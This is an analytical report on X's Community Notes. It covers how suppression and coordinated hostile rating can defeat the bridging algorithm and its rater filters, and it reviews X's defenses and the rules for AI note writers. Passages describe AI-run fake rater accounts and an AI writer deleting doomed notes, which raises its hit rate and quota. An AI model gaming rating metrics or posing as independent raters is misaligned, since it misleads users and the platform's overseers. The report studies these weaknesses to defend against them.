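The paper's discussion section gives a lower figure for the share of good notes suppressed in the baseline with no polarization, 30 to 40 percent. The algorithm published about 20 percent of all notes in that baseline, which provides a check on both figures. The main text sets the spread (standard deviation) of note viewpoints at 0.25, which means that about 36 percent of notes deserved to appear. Publishing 20 percent would then suppress at least 45 percent of the good ones. But the supplement gives the spread as 0.5, which means that only 26 percent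 deserved to appear and suppression could be as low as 23 percent. These different settings may explain the conflicting results. A reasonable estimate is that the algorithm suppressed a third to a half of good notes in the baseline.

Missing ratings are probably the main reason that suppression rose so much, but the researchers also changed other settings between the first test and the main ones. For example, they doubled the spread of note quality, which should have made the task easier because it leaves fewer notes close to the threshold. Some suppression is also deliberate, since the penalty on intercepts pulls scores down, and a note with a true helpfulness of 0.45 can easily end up below 0.40.

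Pollution reached almost 80 percent when the notes themselves were polarized. In the most extreme version, the notes form two groups centered on +1 and −1, far outside the permitted range, and only 1 to 6 percent of all notes deserve to appear. Even a small share of the unhelpful notes will then outnumber the helpful ones. Across all the honest-rater tests, the algorithm rarely published more than 20 percent of the unhelpful notes. In the baseline, the published notes were on average only about 1 percent less helpful than the notes that should have appeared, so most of the wrongly published notes there fell just short of deserving publication.

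Both error rates also rose when raters preferred to rate notes from their own side, and fell when they preferred to rate notes from the other side.

### When some raters are hostile

Truong and colleagues then added raters who tried to hide good notes by reversing their ratings on them, while rating poor notes honestly. When about 12 percent of raters always did this, no good notes appeared (100 percent suppression) and every note that did appear was unhelpful (100 percent pollution). The hostile raters did not need to coordinate. When they reversed their ratings only about 70 percent of the time, the same result required more than 20 percent of raters to be hostile.

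In another set of tests, the hostile raters attacked only good notes with one viewpoint, as partisans might do to protect their own side's posts. Suppression of those notes began to rise when about 5 percent of raters were hostile and reached 100 percent when about 20 percent were. The share of targeted notes that appeared fell from about 20 percent to about 1 percent, while the other side's notes did slightly better than before. Polarization and selective rating among the honest raters made the attack easier. In the worst combination, a hostile 5 percent of raters could suppress 90 percent of the good notes they targeted.

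X filters out unreliable raters by requiring about two-thirds of their early ratings to match the verdicts on notes. The filter ignores notes that never reach a verdict, so hostile raters can evade it by blocking verdicts. Suppose a hostile rater judges 60 notes honestly and votes against 40 good ones. If all 40 still win helpful status, the rater has matched only 60 percent of the verdicts and is removed. But if hostile raters together keep 30 of the 40 from reaching a verdict, the rater has matched 60 of 70 verdicts, or 86 percent, and keeps full influence. In the simulation, the filter caught most hostile raters when they made up less than about 10 percent of all raters, but failed once they passed about 12 percent. When the attack was coordinated, most of the people the filter removed were honest.

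Truong and colleagues attribute the collapse to this failure of the filter. But they report in their supplement that switching the filter off made little difference to the results, so a stricter filter might not prevent the collapse.

The two-camp example suggests another cause. The simulated raters in these tests had no political divide, so a group that consistently reversed its ratings could have created the main disagreement in the data. The model would then place honest and hostile raters at opposite ends of its line. A good note that every honest rater approved and every hostile rater rejected would get the same intercept as note A, 0.33, however small the hostile group was. Bridging prevents a large camp from outvoting a small one, so it would also protect a small group of saboteurs. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why the collapse was so sudden.

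### From simulation to real attacks

The dataset behind the simulation contained 1.15 million raters, so 12 percent would be about 138,000 people and 5 percent about 58,000. Few campaigns could recruit that many. But those percentages are for suppressing a whole class of notes with hostile raters scattered at random, whereas a group that cares about one note can concentrate on it.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) examines that smaller attack. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes at X, and they cite the simulation as complementary to their own work, which is the closest the company has come to a reply. They found that a coordinated group could make its accounts look like people who usually disagree, faking the agreement that bridging rewards. Using historical data, they estimated that fewer than ten such ratings could push up to 10.7 percent of notes with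 below-median scores over the threshold for display. No note that already scored low enough for not-helpful status could be pushed over that threshold. The estimate covers only the core model, without X's other safeguards. It also leaves out the ratings that a note attracts once it is public, which might remove it again.

The simulation by Truong and colleagues also omits many safeguards. It judges notes by the two basic thresholds, and its simulated raters produce only ratings, so it leaves out checks that use the reasons people tick, when they rate or how they found a note. The live system would probably resist a crude attack better, though nobody has measured by how much. On the other hand, the simulated raters behave exactly as the scoring model assumes and differ along only one dimension. Real raters also disagree about other things, which should make the algorithm's task harder.

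Public evidence of real campaigns is limited. Nobody has proved that the Telegram appeal brought down the Kennedy note. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 *Wired* report of politically motivated down-rating. Successful suppression is also hard to detect, because a good note blocked by a campaign has the same "needs more ratings" status as a note on which raters sincerely disagree.

### How much depends on the busiest raters

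A few very active raters can have a large effect on the results without coordinating. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) reran X's algorithm on about 184 million real ratings after removing the most active raters. Removing the top 10 caused 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes (3 percent) to lose helpful status and another 7,768 notes to lose not-helpful status. Removing the top 10,000, about 0.8 percent of raters, reduced the overlap between the old and new sets of not-helpful notes to 69 percent.

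Active raters are also the most politically divided. Among people who rated notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans, the most active tenth leaned Republican. Active raters kept returning to posts by the same authors. In the fitted curve, the number of authors per rater levels off at about 430, compared with 970 if raters had chosen posts at random.

The study probably overstates how fragile the live system is. Nudo and colleagues had to unlock old notes to rerun the scores, whereas X normally fixes a note's status after two weeks. Removing busy raters also removes many ratings, and some notes would lose their status for that reason alone. Removing the same number of ratings at random would be a useful comparison. A large influence also doesn't imply bad faith, since some of these raters may simply be diligent.

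According to Selvam and colleagues, X guards against this problem by recalculating scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters and requiring more ratings for notes that then score too low. With 1.3 million raters, that would exclude about 1,300 people. Nudo and colleagues suggest capping individual activity or giving very active raters less weight. With a cap, the system would also lose some of its hardest-working volunteers while most undecided notes have too few ratings.

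### X's filters and what they miss

The filter on individual raters has more parts than the two-thirds rule. Community Notes' documentation, in a 2024 version, gives the score as

(s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of the person's eligible ratings, s is how many of them matched the verdict, and h is how many notes the person called helpful that other raters overwhelmingly marked as harassment or abuse. Someone with 45 matches out of 50 scores 0.90. Approving one abusive note lowers that to 0.70, and approving a second lowers it to 0.50, below the required 0.66. A rating is eligible only if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and, in most cases, before the note received its first verdict. This prevents people from building a good record by agreeing with old verdicts. Contributors who also write notes need at least five with helpful status for every one with not-helpful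 status, or their ratings stop counting.

Filtering raters by their agreement with the outcome can also lead them to conform. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) argues that X's rule may make ratings less diverse and reduce coverage of controversial subjects, because raters who expect to be in the minority have a reason not to take part. It proposes weighting raters by how reliably the model predicts their ratings, whether or not those ratings match the outcome. This removes the pressure to agree but, like the similar scheme that Goyal and colleagues rejected, may favor committed partisans.

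Other checks look for patterns across accounts. One, described by Selvam and colleagues, searches for groups of raters whose activity is suspiciously similar. It can drop their ratings, or recalculate scores without them to find notes whose scores depend on the group. It becomes more effective as a group reuses its accounts, because each new target adds to the pattern. According to Community Notes' scoring guide, the model that delays doubtful notes has also taken sudden bursts of ratings into account since March 2025. X's *コミュニティノートのアップデート*, a slide deck on a Japanese government website, lists a further feature aimed at coordination between note writers and raters. A system for checking AI claims would need something similar, because the company whose AI writes the claims has a motive to influence the ratings.

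X also requires at least four helpful ratings from raters on each side of zero. This stops a note from appearing when only one or two people from the other camp rated it helpful, but it adds little protection against accounts that already pose as members of both camps.

Most of these rules make it harder to publish a bad note but don't help a good note that hostile raters have voted down. A rule that adds another condition for display can even help saboteurs, because they only need to make a note fail one condition. The search for similar raters is an exception, because dropping a group's ratings can raise a score as well as lower it. Truong and colleagues suggest a filter aimed at people who persistently undervalue published notes, which would target suppression more directly but carry the same risk of losing dissenting experts.

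### Checking the score against raters who were asked

Coordinated raters depend on being able to choose which notes they rate. To counter this, X now uses a check that Selvam and colleagues developed and deployed. Some contributors find a note themselves, while others rate it because X asked them to, through a notification or the "Needs Your Help" tab. X calculates a second score from the ratings it asked for. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, the note can't get helpful status.

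For example, suppose 40 honest people, 20 from each camp, have rated a note, and half of each camp like it. With μ at 0.17 and no penalties, the note scores 0.33 and stays hidden. Then ten coordinated accounts rate it helpful, five of them posing as members of each camp. Approval rises to 60 percent and the score to 0.43, enough for the note to appear. Among the raters that X asked, approval is still about 50 percent and the score about 0.33, so the 0.10 gap between the two scores shows that something is wrong.

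But chance can produce a gap of the same size. With 20 invited raters, approval typically varies by 11 percentage points from one sample to another, and reducing that to 2.5 points takes about 400 raters. A small permitted gap would therefore block many honest notes that have few ratings, while a large one would let a modest attack through. The check works best on notes that many invited people have rated, but those notes need its protection least.

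The invited group should also be a random sample, but on X it is only partly random. The system selects whom to notify, but contributors choose whether to respond, and people with strong opinions may respond more often. A designer could record who received each invitation and compare those who responded with those who did not.

As described, the check only blocks notes, but it could also help detect suppression. If invited raters like a note much more than the raters who chose to rate it do, someone may be suppressing it, and the system could invite more people to rate it.

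### Identity checks and the price of an account

Sampling makes an attack more expensive because most of the attacker's accounts are never invited to rate. If the system invites 1 percent of raters, a group needs about a hundred times as many accounts to place the same number in the sample. Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note in a system without this protection costs about $30, nearly all of it for the phone plans behind ten verified accounts. A hundredfold increase brings that to about $3,000, which would stop a prankster but probably not a government or a company with a product to defend.

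Manipulating the score mainly requires getting enough accounts, so stricter identity checks are the obvious way to make it harder still. X requires a phone number from a trusted carrier. Meta requires an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Two-factor authentication protects an account against theft, but it doesn't show that the owner has only one. Requiring official identity documents would make duplicate accounts much harder to create, but it would exclude people who lack the documents or who would be in danger if a leak linked them to their ratings.

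Other ways of making manipulation harder also affect honest raters. Tests that raters are human slow everyone down, and a higher score threshold hides more good notes. X could stop publishing its ratings, which help attackers study the system, but outside researchers could then no longer check it. Selvam and colleagues used the public data and code to find the weakness they later helped fix. Truong and colleagues had to study X's system because neither Meta nor TikTok gives researchers access to its data or algorithm. Publishing with a delay, as X does, seems a reasonable compromise.

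### Giving raters influence according to their record

X's filter either counts a person's ratings in full or ignores them. The weighted model that Goyal and colleagues proposed for saving ratings can also limit the damage from bad ones, because it adjusts each person's influence gradually. If d is what remains of each rating without lenience and viewpoint, and q is the note's estimated quality, the person's weight is

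ρ = (Σ d·q + λ) / (Σ q² + λ)

with negative values set to zero. The constant λ keeps newcomers close to 1. If a person's ratings rise and fall in step with quality, d equals q and the weight is 1. Random ratings make the first sum close to zero, so the weight shrinks as the person's record grows. Someone who consistently votes against good notes and for bad ones eventually gets a weight of zero.

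To test this, the researchers took 172,780 active raters from the real data and replaced the ratings of some of them. A third of the altered raters voted purely by viewpoint, a third at random, and a third rated everything helpful. With 1,000 altered raters, their average weight fell to 0.48, while the average for honest raters stayed at 1.00. Even with 100,000 altered raters, more than half of the total, their average weight was 0.62, compared with 1.12 for honest raters.

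Coordinated suppression was harder to resist. The researchers formed 100 groups of raters with established records and had each group vote "not helpful" on high-scoring notes from the other side. They measured the squared change in the notes' scores. Squaring somewhat overstates the benefit, so the last column of the table converts the change to ordinary distance.

| Raters in each group | Reduction in squared change | Reduction in typical distance |
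|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 4% |
| 20 | 29% | 16% |
| 40 | 39% | 22% |
| 80 | 31% | 17% |

The weighted model helped least against the smallest groups, which are also the easiest to organize. All the targets had at least 200 ratings before the attack, so we can learn little from the test about notes with only ten ratings. The test also measured how far scores moved, but not how many notes would have lost helpful status.

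The modest results make sense because these raters had earned their weights through ordinary behavior before the attack. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that any reputation score gives people a reason to manipulate it. An account can build a good record and then use it against the few notes its owner cares about. They suggest giving recent behavior more weight, so that such an account would lose its influence sooner. A designer could also estimate separate weights for each subject, so that good ratings on scams wouldn't earn influence over notes on elections. However, many raters would have too short a record on any one subject.

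### Accounts run by AI

AI could make large groups of fake raters cheaper to operate. Selvam and colleagues estimate that a rating takes about ten seconds of human work, worth roughly five cents, and that automation could reduce this cost to almost nothing, though they note that no Community Notes product offers a public interface for submitting ratings. Accounts already cost more than the labor, so phone checks and invitations still make an attack more expensive. Searches for suspiciously similar behavior may become less reliable, because software can give each account a different and plausible history.

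AI raters would be a problem even if nobody meant any harm. Suppose many volunteers let the same assistant decide how to rate notes. The system would count them as separate people, although they would tend to make the same mistakes. When the errors of n raters have a correlation of r, their average is only as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

independent raters. With a correlation of 0.5, 40 raters are worth about two. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about eight. If the assistant runs on the same model that wrote the notes, the raters may also miss exactly the errors that the writer made.

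Identity checks don't prevent automated ratings, since a real person with one verified account can still let software choose their ratings. Banning the practice is sensible but hard to enforce. A designer could periodically ask a random sample of raters to judge notes under supervision and compare the results with their usual ratings. If raters agree with each other much more in ordinary use than under supervision, many of them may be relying on the same tool.

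### How to notice an attack

An attack on one side's notes can be detected because far fewer of them are published. In the simulation by Truong and colleagues, the targeted side's publication rate fell by about 95 percent, while the other side's hardly changed. But the researchers warn against using the note factor to tell which side a note is on, because the attack distorts that estimate too. The political position of the post's author is a safer guide, since raters can't change it.

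Indiscriminate sabotage is harder to notice because it affects both sides. Expert audits of undecided notes would help detect it. If the share of these notes that are accurate rises while the number of ratings per note stays the same, raters may be rejecting good work. A sudden rise over a few weeks would be more suspicious than a slow one, which could also come from a change in the subjects people write about.

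Finding the accounts responsible is a separate task, and investigators who start with a list of suspects can easily find patterns that confirm their suspicions. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) describes a method that first identifies distorted outcomes without looking at who took part, then ranks accounts by how often they participated in those outcomes. The method is designed for campaigns that reuse accounts, so it would not suit a group that discards them after one attack. According to the paper, an account's high score does not prove intent or wrongdoing, so investigators also need independent evidence and human review.

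Suppose 1,000 of 172,780 raters are hostile, and a test catches 88 percent of them while wrongly flagging 10 percent of everyone else, which is about the accuracy Goyal and colleagues' weights achieved against careless and partisan raters. The test would flag 880 hostile raters and more than 17,000 honest ones. Expelling everyone it flagged would do more damage than the attack, so a designer should use such a test to reduce the weight of suspicious ratings and to choose which accounts a person reviews.

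## Setting entry rules for AI note writers

Bridging depends on human raters, but software can write the notes. Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, propose that both people and AI write notes while only people decide which ones appear. X follows this principle and labels AI-written notes in purple text on the rating form.

X said it let AI write notes to get more notes, sooner. Indicator suspected in July 2025 that X was also responding to a long decline in the number of human-written notes. But because AI can write far more notes than volunteers can rate, X needs rules about who may submit notes, how many, and on which posts. X had not published its entry criteria when Purnell studied the program earlier in 2026. Miller and colleagues described them in September, along with measurements from June.

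### The entry test

A developer needs an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and doesn't already belong to a contributor. The AI then writes notes in a test mode, and X's software checks the 50 most recent. At least 95 percent must have links that open, so at most two can have broken links. At least 98 percent must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse, so at most one can fail.

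The last check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X trained on past ratings. It predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claim and avoids opinion. X compares the new writer's scores with those of notes that already have helpful status. At least 15 of the writer's 50 notes must score above the bottom fifth of those notes, and no more than 15 may score in the bottom twentieth. This standard is fairly lenient, because out of 50 typical notes with helpful status, 40 would score above the bottom fifth and only two or three would fall in the bottom twentieth.

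Of the 65 accounts that started the test, 13 never submitted 50 notes. Of the other 52, five failed the ClaimOpinion check and 47 passed, but 15 of the 47 never went on to publish anything. Developers can also prepare for the test, because X's developer documentation describes how to have a draft evaluated before submitting it. Li and Bakker used ClaimOpinion as a filter in their own writer. A pass therefore shows that a developer can produce notes that score well on ClaimOpinion, possibly after discarding many that didn't.

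None of the three checks tests whether a note is true. A link passes if the page loads, even if the page is unrelated to the note. The link check might also penalize good sources. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes building a note writer for election rumors and finding that state and local government sites often block automated visitors. If those sites also block X's checker, a writer that cites county election offices could fail the check where one that cites news reports would pass.

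X has admitted some weak AI writers. CJR found that quality depends heavily on how each developer designs the bot. Purnell identified two AI accounts that earned helpful status for only 31.6 and 46.2 percent of their notes that reached a verdict, compared with 68.5 percent for human-written notes. X relies on the daily quota to limit the damage from such writers.

### How many notes a writer may submit

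The quota depends on the hit rate, which is the number of notes with helpful status minus the number with not-helpful status, divided by the number of notes counted. X calculates it over the last 14 days and over the last 100 notes, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings, because Miller and colleagues didn't want to penalize writers for covering posts that few people see.

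| Hit rate (h) | Notes allowed per day | Value of one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 300 × h | 3 notes |
| 5% to 10% | 15 + 700 × (h − 0.05) | 7 notes |
| 10% to 15% | 50 + 3,000 × (h − 0.10) | 30 notes |
| 15% to 20% | 200 + 6,000 × (h − 0.15) | 60 notes |
| 20% or more | 500 | None |

Suppose 18 of a writer's 100 counted notes gain helpful status, 4 get not-helpful status and the rest stay undecided. The hit rate is (18 − 4) / 100, or 14 percent, and the quota is 50 + 3,000 × 0.04 = 170 notes a day. Human-written notes, with 10.4 percent helpful and 9.0 percent not helpful, have a hit rate of 1.4 percent. An AI with that rate could write about four notes a day, which X would round up to its usual minimum of five. Miller and colleagues intended that an AI would have to do much better than people do in order to write at scale.

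X also limits how fast a writer's quota can grow. The quota can't exceed five times the writer's average daily output over the past 30 days, so if the writer in the example had averaged 20 notes a day, it could submit 100 instead of 170. A new writer gets 10 notes a day until it has submitted 20. If the average always covers a full 30 days, even a new writer with a perfect record would need about five weeks to reach 500 a day. The developer documentation also lists a limit of 250 submission requests a day. If that limit still applies, a single account could use only half of the top quota.

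Two cut-offs override the formula after several bad verdicts. If three of a writer's last five verdicts are "not helpful", the quota drops to five notes a day. If eight of the last ten are, it drops to two. The weaker of Purnell's two accounts would meet the first cut-off about four-fifths of the time. Good writers will occasionally meet it too. The writer in the example has 4 bad verdicts out of 22, and will be under the cut-off about 4.5 percent of the time if they fall at random. That seems acceptable, since the cut-off can stop a broken bot within a few verdicts.

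### Four feeds of posts

People can write a note on any post, but AI writers choose posts from feeds that X compiles using signs that users want a note. Posts enter the largest feed first and move into the smaller ones as more users request a note. In the table, coverage means what share of the posts with a successful human-written note also appeared in the feed.

| Feed | What puts a post there | Posts per day | Median age of post | Coverage |
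|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests for a note | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | Several requests, weaker overall signal | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | An indirect sign, such as someone asking Grok whether the post is true | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

The XXL feed is 57 times the size of the Small feed but covers only three times as many of the posts that people successfully annotated. A random post from the Small feed is therefore about 19 times as likely to be one of those posts as a random post from the XXL feed. Moving from XL to XXL nearly quadruples the number of posts but adds only three percentage points of coverage. A writer mainly gains time, since a tenth of the posts in the XXL feed are at most nine minutes old.

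To get access to any feed beyond the Small one, an AI note writer must have at least 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5 percent, and not-helpful status on no more than 10 percent of its notes. For the XXL feed, it must also have 100 more helpful verdicts than not-helpful ones in the past 90 days. Miller and colleagues say these conditions keep a writer's access in proportion to its benefit to users.

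The XXL condition favors writers that cover every subject. A bot that covers one subject and submits five notes a day produces 450 in 90 days, so it needs a hit rate of 22 percent to qualify. A general writer that submits 100 a day needs a hit rate of just over 1 percent, although it must still satisfy the 5 percent rule. In June, AI writers other than the Community Writer wrote 95 percent of their notes on posts from the two smallest feeds, where posts are typically ten hours old.

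### Inside the Community Writer

The Community Writer draws on all four feeds. Its Notable Post Model predicts which posts will end up with a helpful note, based on user engagement with the post, its content, and how notes on the same author's earlier posts fared. The writer handles posts from the smallest feeds and with the highest scores first, so a backlog mostly delays the least promising posts. The model keeps every post from the Small feed, where users have already shown strong demand, but discards most of the XXL feed.

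Two language models then search the web and X for information about each remaining post. One is Grok 4.20, a general-purpose model working from detailed instructions. The other is CN Grok, a version trained on Community Notes data. It also receives the sources users suggested most often when requesting a note. Either model can produce no note if the post needs no correction or good sources are lacking. Otherwise, each drafts up to three notes, and ClaimOpinion picks each model's best one.

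The surviving drafts go through further filters:

- Another customized Grok model predicts whether raters will approve the note. It is more lenient when many users have asked for one.
- A second filter compares the draft with 100 of the writer's recent successes and 100 recent failures, and rejects it if it repeats a specific mistake.
- If the post contains images or video, a third filter compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the linked pages. A note claiming that a clip shows an older event must link to a page containing the same clip.

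In June, 28 percent of Small feed posts with a draft led to a submission, compared with 12 percent of those from the XXL feed, where the filters are stricter. If both models produce an acceptable note, the writer submits CN Grok's. On a random tenth of posts, it may also submit the other model's note.

If the writer has handled a post within 45 minutes of publication, it can also try again 45 minutes later, by which time users may have suggested sources. It redrafts a note after one hour and again after three if the note hasn't earned helpful status, but submits the new version only if it differs meaningfully from the old one.

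After a note is out, the software checks its ratings every 60 seconds. Once there are three, a Deletion Model estimates whether the note can still succeed. It uses the number of ratings of each kind and the reasons raters ticked, grouped by whether the raters' viewpoints are negative, neutral or positive. It deletes a note with three or four ratings only when it is highly confident that the note will fail, and applies a lower standard from five ratings on.

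Other developers put more effort into deciding when not to write. Li and Bakker's note writer skipped 29.0 percent of the posts it retrieved because people were unlikely to see them as misleading, and another 6.9 percent for lack of evidence. The first version of nathanpmyoung's bot published too many mediocre notes, and the developer then added filters for sarcasm and trivial corrections.

### What the quota rewards

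The quota rewards approval, so a writer does best by choosing posts on which raters will agree. This can discourage pointless notes, but it is a problem when the posts that most need correcting divide people.

X's quota rule penalizes writers when raters disagree about their notes, but not when few people rate them. Suppose the writer with 18 helpful and 4 not-helpful notes out of 100 adds 20 notes on election rumors, all of which attract plenty of ratings. One is rated helpful, and the other 19 stay undecided because raters disagree. The hit rate falls to (19 − 4) / 120, or 12.5 percent, and the quota drops from 170 notes a day to 125. If those 19 undecided notes had been on obscure posts and received fewer than 10 ratings each, they would not have counted against the writer in the 14-day calculation.

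A note correcting a real rumor can have a much lower chance of appearing than that. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a false claim that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Contributors proposed fifty notes correcting it, and none appeared. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan describes a bot for the journalism nonprofit Poynter Institute that covers only American politics, and expects it to get a low helpfulness rating. Its operator accepts that because the aim is to test whether a bot can address political misinformation at all, but a developer who wanted a large quota would choose another subject.

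Purnell's data suggest the pressure is weaker than these cases imply. X displayed 15.8 percent of AI-written notes on politics, compared with 18.0 percent of all AI-written notes and 5.7 percent of human-written notes on politics. But the AI writers chose which political posts to attempt, and "politics" includes easy corrections such as misdated videos. For a writer with a hit rate between 15 and 20 percent, a drop of two percentage points also means 120 fewer notes a day.

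The Notable Post Model could reinforce the pattern. It learns from which posts ended up with a helpful note, and it uses the post author's history with notes. If notes on a polarizing politician keep failing to be rated helpful, the model will tend to score that politician's next post lower, whether or not the post is false. Fewer notes would then be attempted on that politician's posts, leaving the model fewer successes to learn from.

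A designer could weaken this incentive by comparing each writer's hit rate with the average for the same subject, so that 8 percent on elections might earn the same quota as 25 percent on scams. Writers would then have a reason to mislabel their subjects, so someone else would have to assign the labels. A designer could also let each writer submit a few notes a day that don't affect its quota. Under either option, raters would spend more time on notes that fail, which X built the quota to prevent.

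The quota also gives writers no reason to confirm that a post is accurate. Purnell found that every AI-written note called its post misleading, and attributed this to the interface offering no alternative. X's developer guide does list "not misleading" as a valid choice, but proposing such a note would use up quota on something X never shows the public.

### Deleting notes before the crowd decides

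Miller and colleagues defend early deletion as a way to save raters' time, because a note that is going to fail would otherwise keep collecting ratings that could go to a better one. They add that volunteers find it satisfying when a note they rated later appears, which may keep them in the program. Human ratings also trigger the deletion, so the crowd has some influence over it.

But three raters are a small sample, and the first three may not be typical. Suppose 62 percent of each camp would like a note, enough for it to appear eventually under the assumptions used earlier for notes with few ratings. The chance that its first three raters all reject it is 0.38³, or about 5 percent. If the first raters are mostly fans of the post's author and only 40 percent of them like the note, the chance rises to 22 percent. The Deletion Model takes viewpoint into account and wouldn't necessarily delete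 a note after three rejections, so these figures illustrate the risk but don't estimate the model's error rate. Notes on contested posts are most at risk, because they need support from a camp that may not have rated them yet.

Deleting bad notes also helps a writer's quota. X still counts a deleted note as a submission, but a not-helpful verdict subtracts one from the hit rate's numerator, and a deletion doesn't. If the writer in the example had deleted its four bad notes in time, its hit rate would have been 18 percent instead of 14, and its quota 380 notes a day instead of 170. Deleted notes also don't count toward the two cut-offs, which include only notes with a verdict. Only writers that meet the XXL feed's requirement of 100 net helpful notes can see their ratings in real time, so newcomers and small specialist bots can't use this method.

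A designer can measure how many good notes are lost to early deletion by sparing a random 5 percent of the notes marked for deletion and letting people finish rating them. If almost none of the spared notes succeed, early deletion loses few good notes. If spared notes about elections succeed more often than those about scams, the model should have a higher threshold for deleting notes on contested subjects.

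### When the platform is also a contestant

By October 2026, X itself was clearly producing most AI-written notes, rather than the hobbyists and researchers Indicator had described in May. DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that six accounts using the Community Writer produced more than 90 percent of AI-written notes in September, and 55 percent of all notes with helpful status. DiResta argues that X has reclaimed much of the power that Community Notes was meant to give its users.

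Miller and colleagues answer that the Community Writer follows the same rules as everyone else. It runs outside the company's internal systems, gets its posts through the public interface, and faces the same entry test, quota and human raters. They have released its code, which lists the accounts it uses. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told Indicator that people value AI-written notes, citing the growing number on display.

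Outsiders are still at a disadvantage under equal rules. The Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes in June, while Li and Bakker's study, whose size was determined by its budget for AI services, produced 1,614 in three months. DiResta points out that outsiders must pay to use Grok or to search X, whose posts are among the most cited sources in notes, while X's engineers can do both for free. X's terms also forbid developers to train a foundation model on its content, which, read literally, would stop an outsider from building an equivalent of CN Grok.

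The quota also applies to each account separately, so an operator with several accounts can exceed it. In June, the Community Writer submitted roughly 40,000 notes, or about 1,400 a day, nearly three times the maximum for one account. Miller and colleagues say they use several accounts to test new features without disrupting the main system. A quota per operator would cap the total across accounts, but it would also remove many notes that raters found helpful.

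The conflict of interest would be worse in a system for checking AI claims if the company whose model makes the claims also ran the largest checker. That company shouldn't control the entry test or decide which claims reach rival checkers. Purnell suggests that X reward or require transparency from AI writers, and naming the operator of each account would be an easy first step. Operators could also publish what they chose not to check, as Mahadevan's bot already does with a public list of recent posts it reviewed but did not annotate.

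## How AI-written notes have fared with human raters

X's raters judge AI-written notes under the same rules as human ones, so the two can be compared by the share of each that X displays. Three studies by outside researchers had conflicting results. Li and Bakker found that X displayed a larger share of human notes. Purnell found that it displayed a much larger share of AI notes, as did De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*.

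| Study | Period | Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | One AI writer and people, on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Purnell | September 2025 to March 2026 | All AI writers and all other contributors, on any post | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | February to early May 2026 | All AI writers and all other contributors, on any post | 14.1% | 9.0% |

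These figures leave out Collaborative Notes, which AI drafts and volunteers help revise, and of which X displayed only 1.8 percent.

### Why the headline rates conflict

The studies conflict mostly because their rates for human-written notes differ. The human rate is about 9 percent across all posts, but 18 percent on the posts that Li and Bakker's AI writer also covered. AI writers work mainly from posts that users have flagged, which tend to have an audience and something to correct, while people also write about posts that hardly anyone sees. This difference in posts probably explains a good part of the AI lead in the two broader studies.

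The broad human rate of 8.9 percent also includes notes that defend a post as accurate, which X never shows and AI writers don't submit. These notes made up about 18 percent of the human notes in Purnell's data, and excluding them would raise the rate to at most 10.9 percent.

Some of the notes classified as human are automated. Purnell identified AI writers by how their accounts had joined the program, so an automated account that joined as an ordinary contributor counts as a person. Indicator traced the most active contributor to Web3 Antivirus, a security startup that uses an automated process to publish notes on cryptocurrency scams. Volunteers can also use chatbots, and Li and Bakker found that 2.6 percent of human notes linked to Grok's answers, compared with 0.4 percent of the notes from their own AI writer.

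### One AI writer against people on the same posts

Li and Bakker's study is the most informative of the three because it compares notes on the same posts. Their AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on about half of those posts, and 42,521 raters gave 108,169 ratings. On the 814 posts that had both kinds of note, X displayed 13.3 percent of the AI notes, almost the same share as across all 1,597 posts. So the posts that people chose to ignore don't explain why X displayed AI notes less often than human ones.

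Timing is a better explanation. People could write a note as soon as they saw a post, but the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged it. Its notes usually came after the human ones and received fewer than half as many ratings, and the scoring model keeps scores low for notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker therefore repeated the comparison on notes with more ratings, and on notes written at about the same time.

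| Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Written within 60 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Written within 30 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 20.7% |

The human lead mostly disappears, but neither check is conclusive. Notes can gain ratings because X has displayed them, so requiring 30 ratings partly selects for notes that had already succeeded. The 60-minute comparison covers only 190 AI notes and 215 human notes, so it could miss a real difference of several points in either direction.

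A third check uses scores that Li and Bakker recalculated from people who had rated every note on a post, so the AI and human notes had the same audience. After an adjustment for differences between posts, AI notes scored about 0.02 higher, a small but statistically significant lead. The difference in how many AI and human notes would qualify for display was not statistically significant. Because these raters had read all the notes on a post, one note may have influenced their opinion of the next, and the data don't record which they read first.

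### A lead that shrinks on the right

The AI writer's advantage is clearer in the individual ratings. Li and Bakker sorted raters by their position on X's line of disagreement and averaged the share of "helpful" ratings across notes.

| Raters | "Helpful" ratings, AI notes | "Helpful" ratings, human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Near the center | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

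They then fitted a statistical model that allows for some notes being better than others and some raters being more lenient. If f is the rater factor, with negative values on the left, the model's estimate of the AI advantage is

0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

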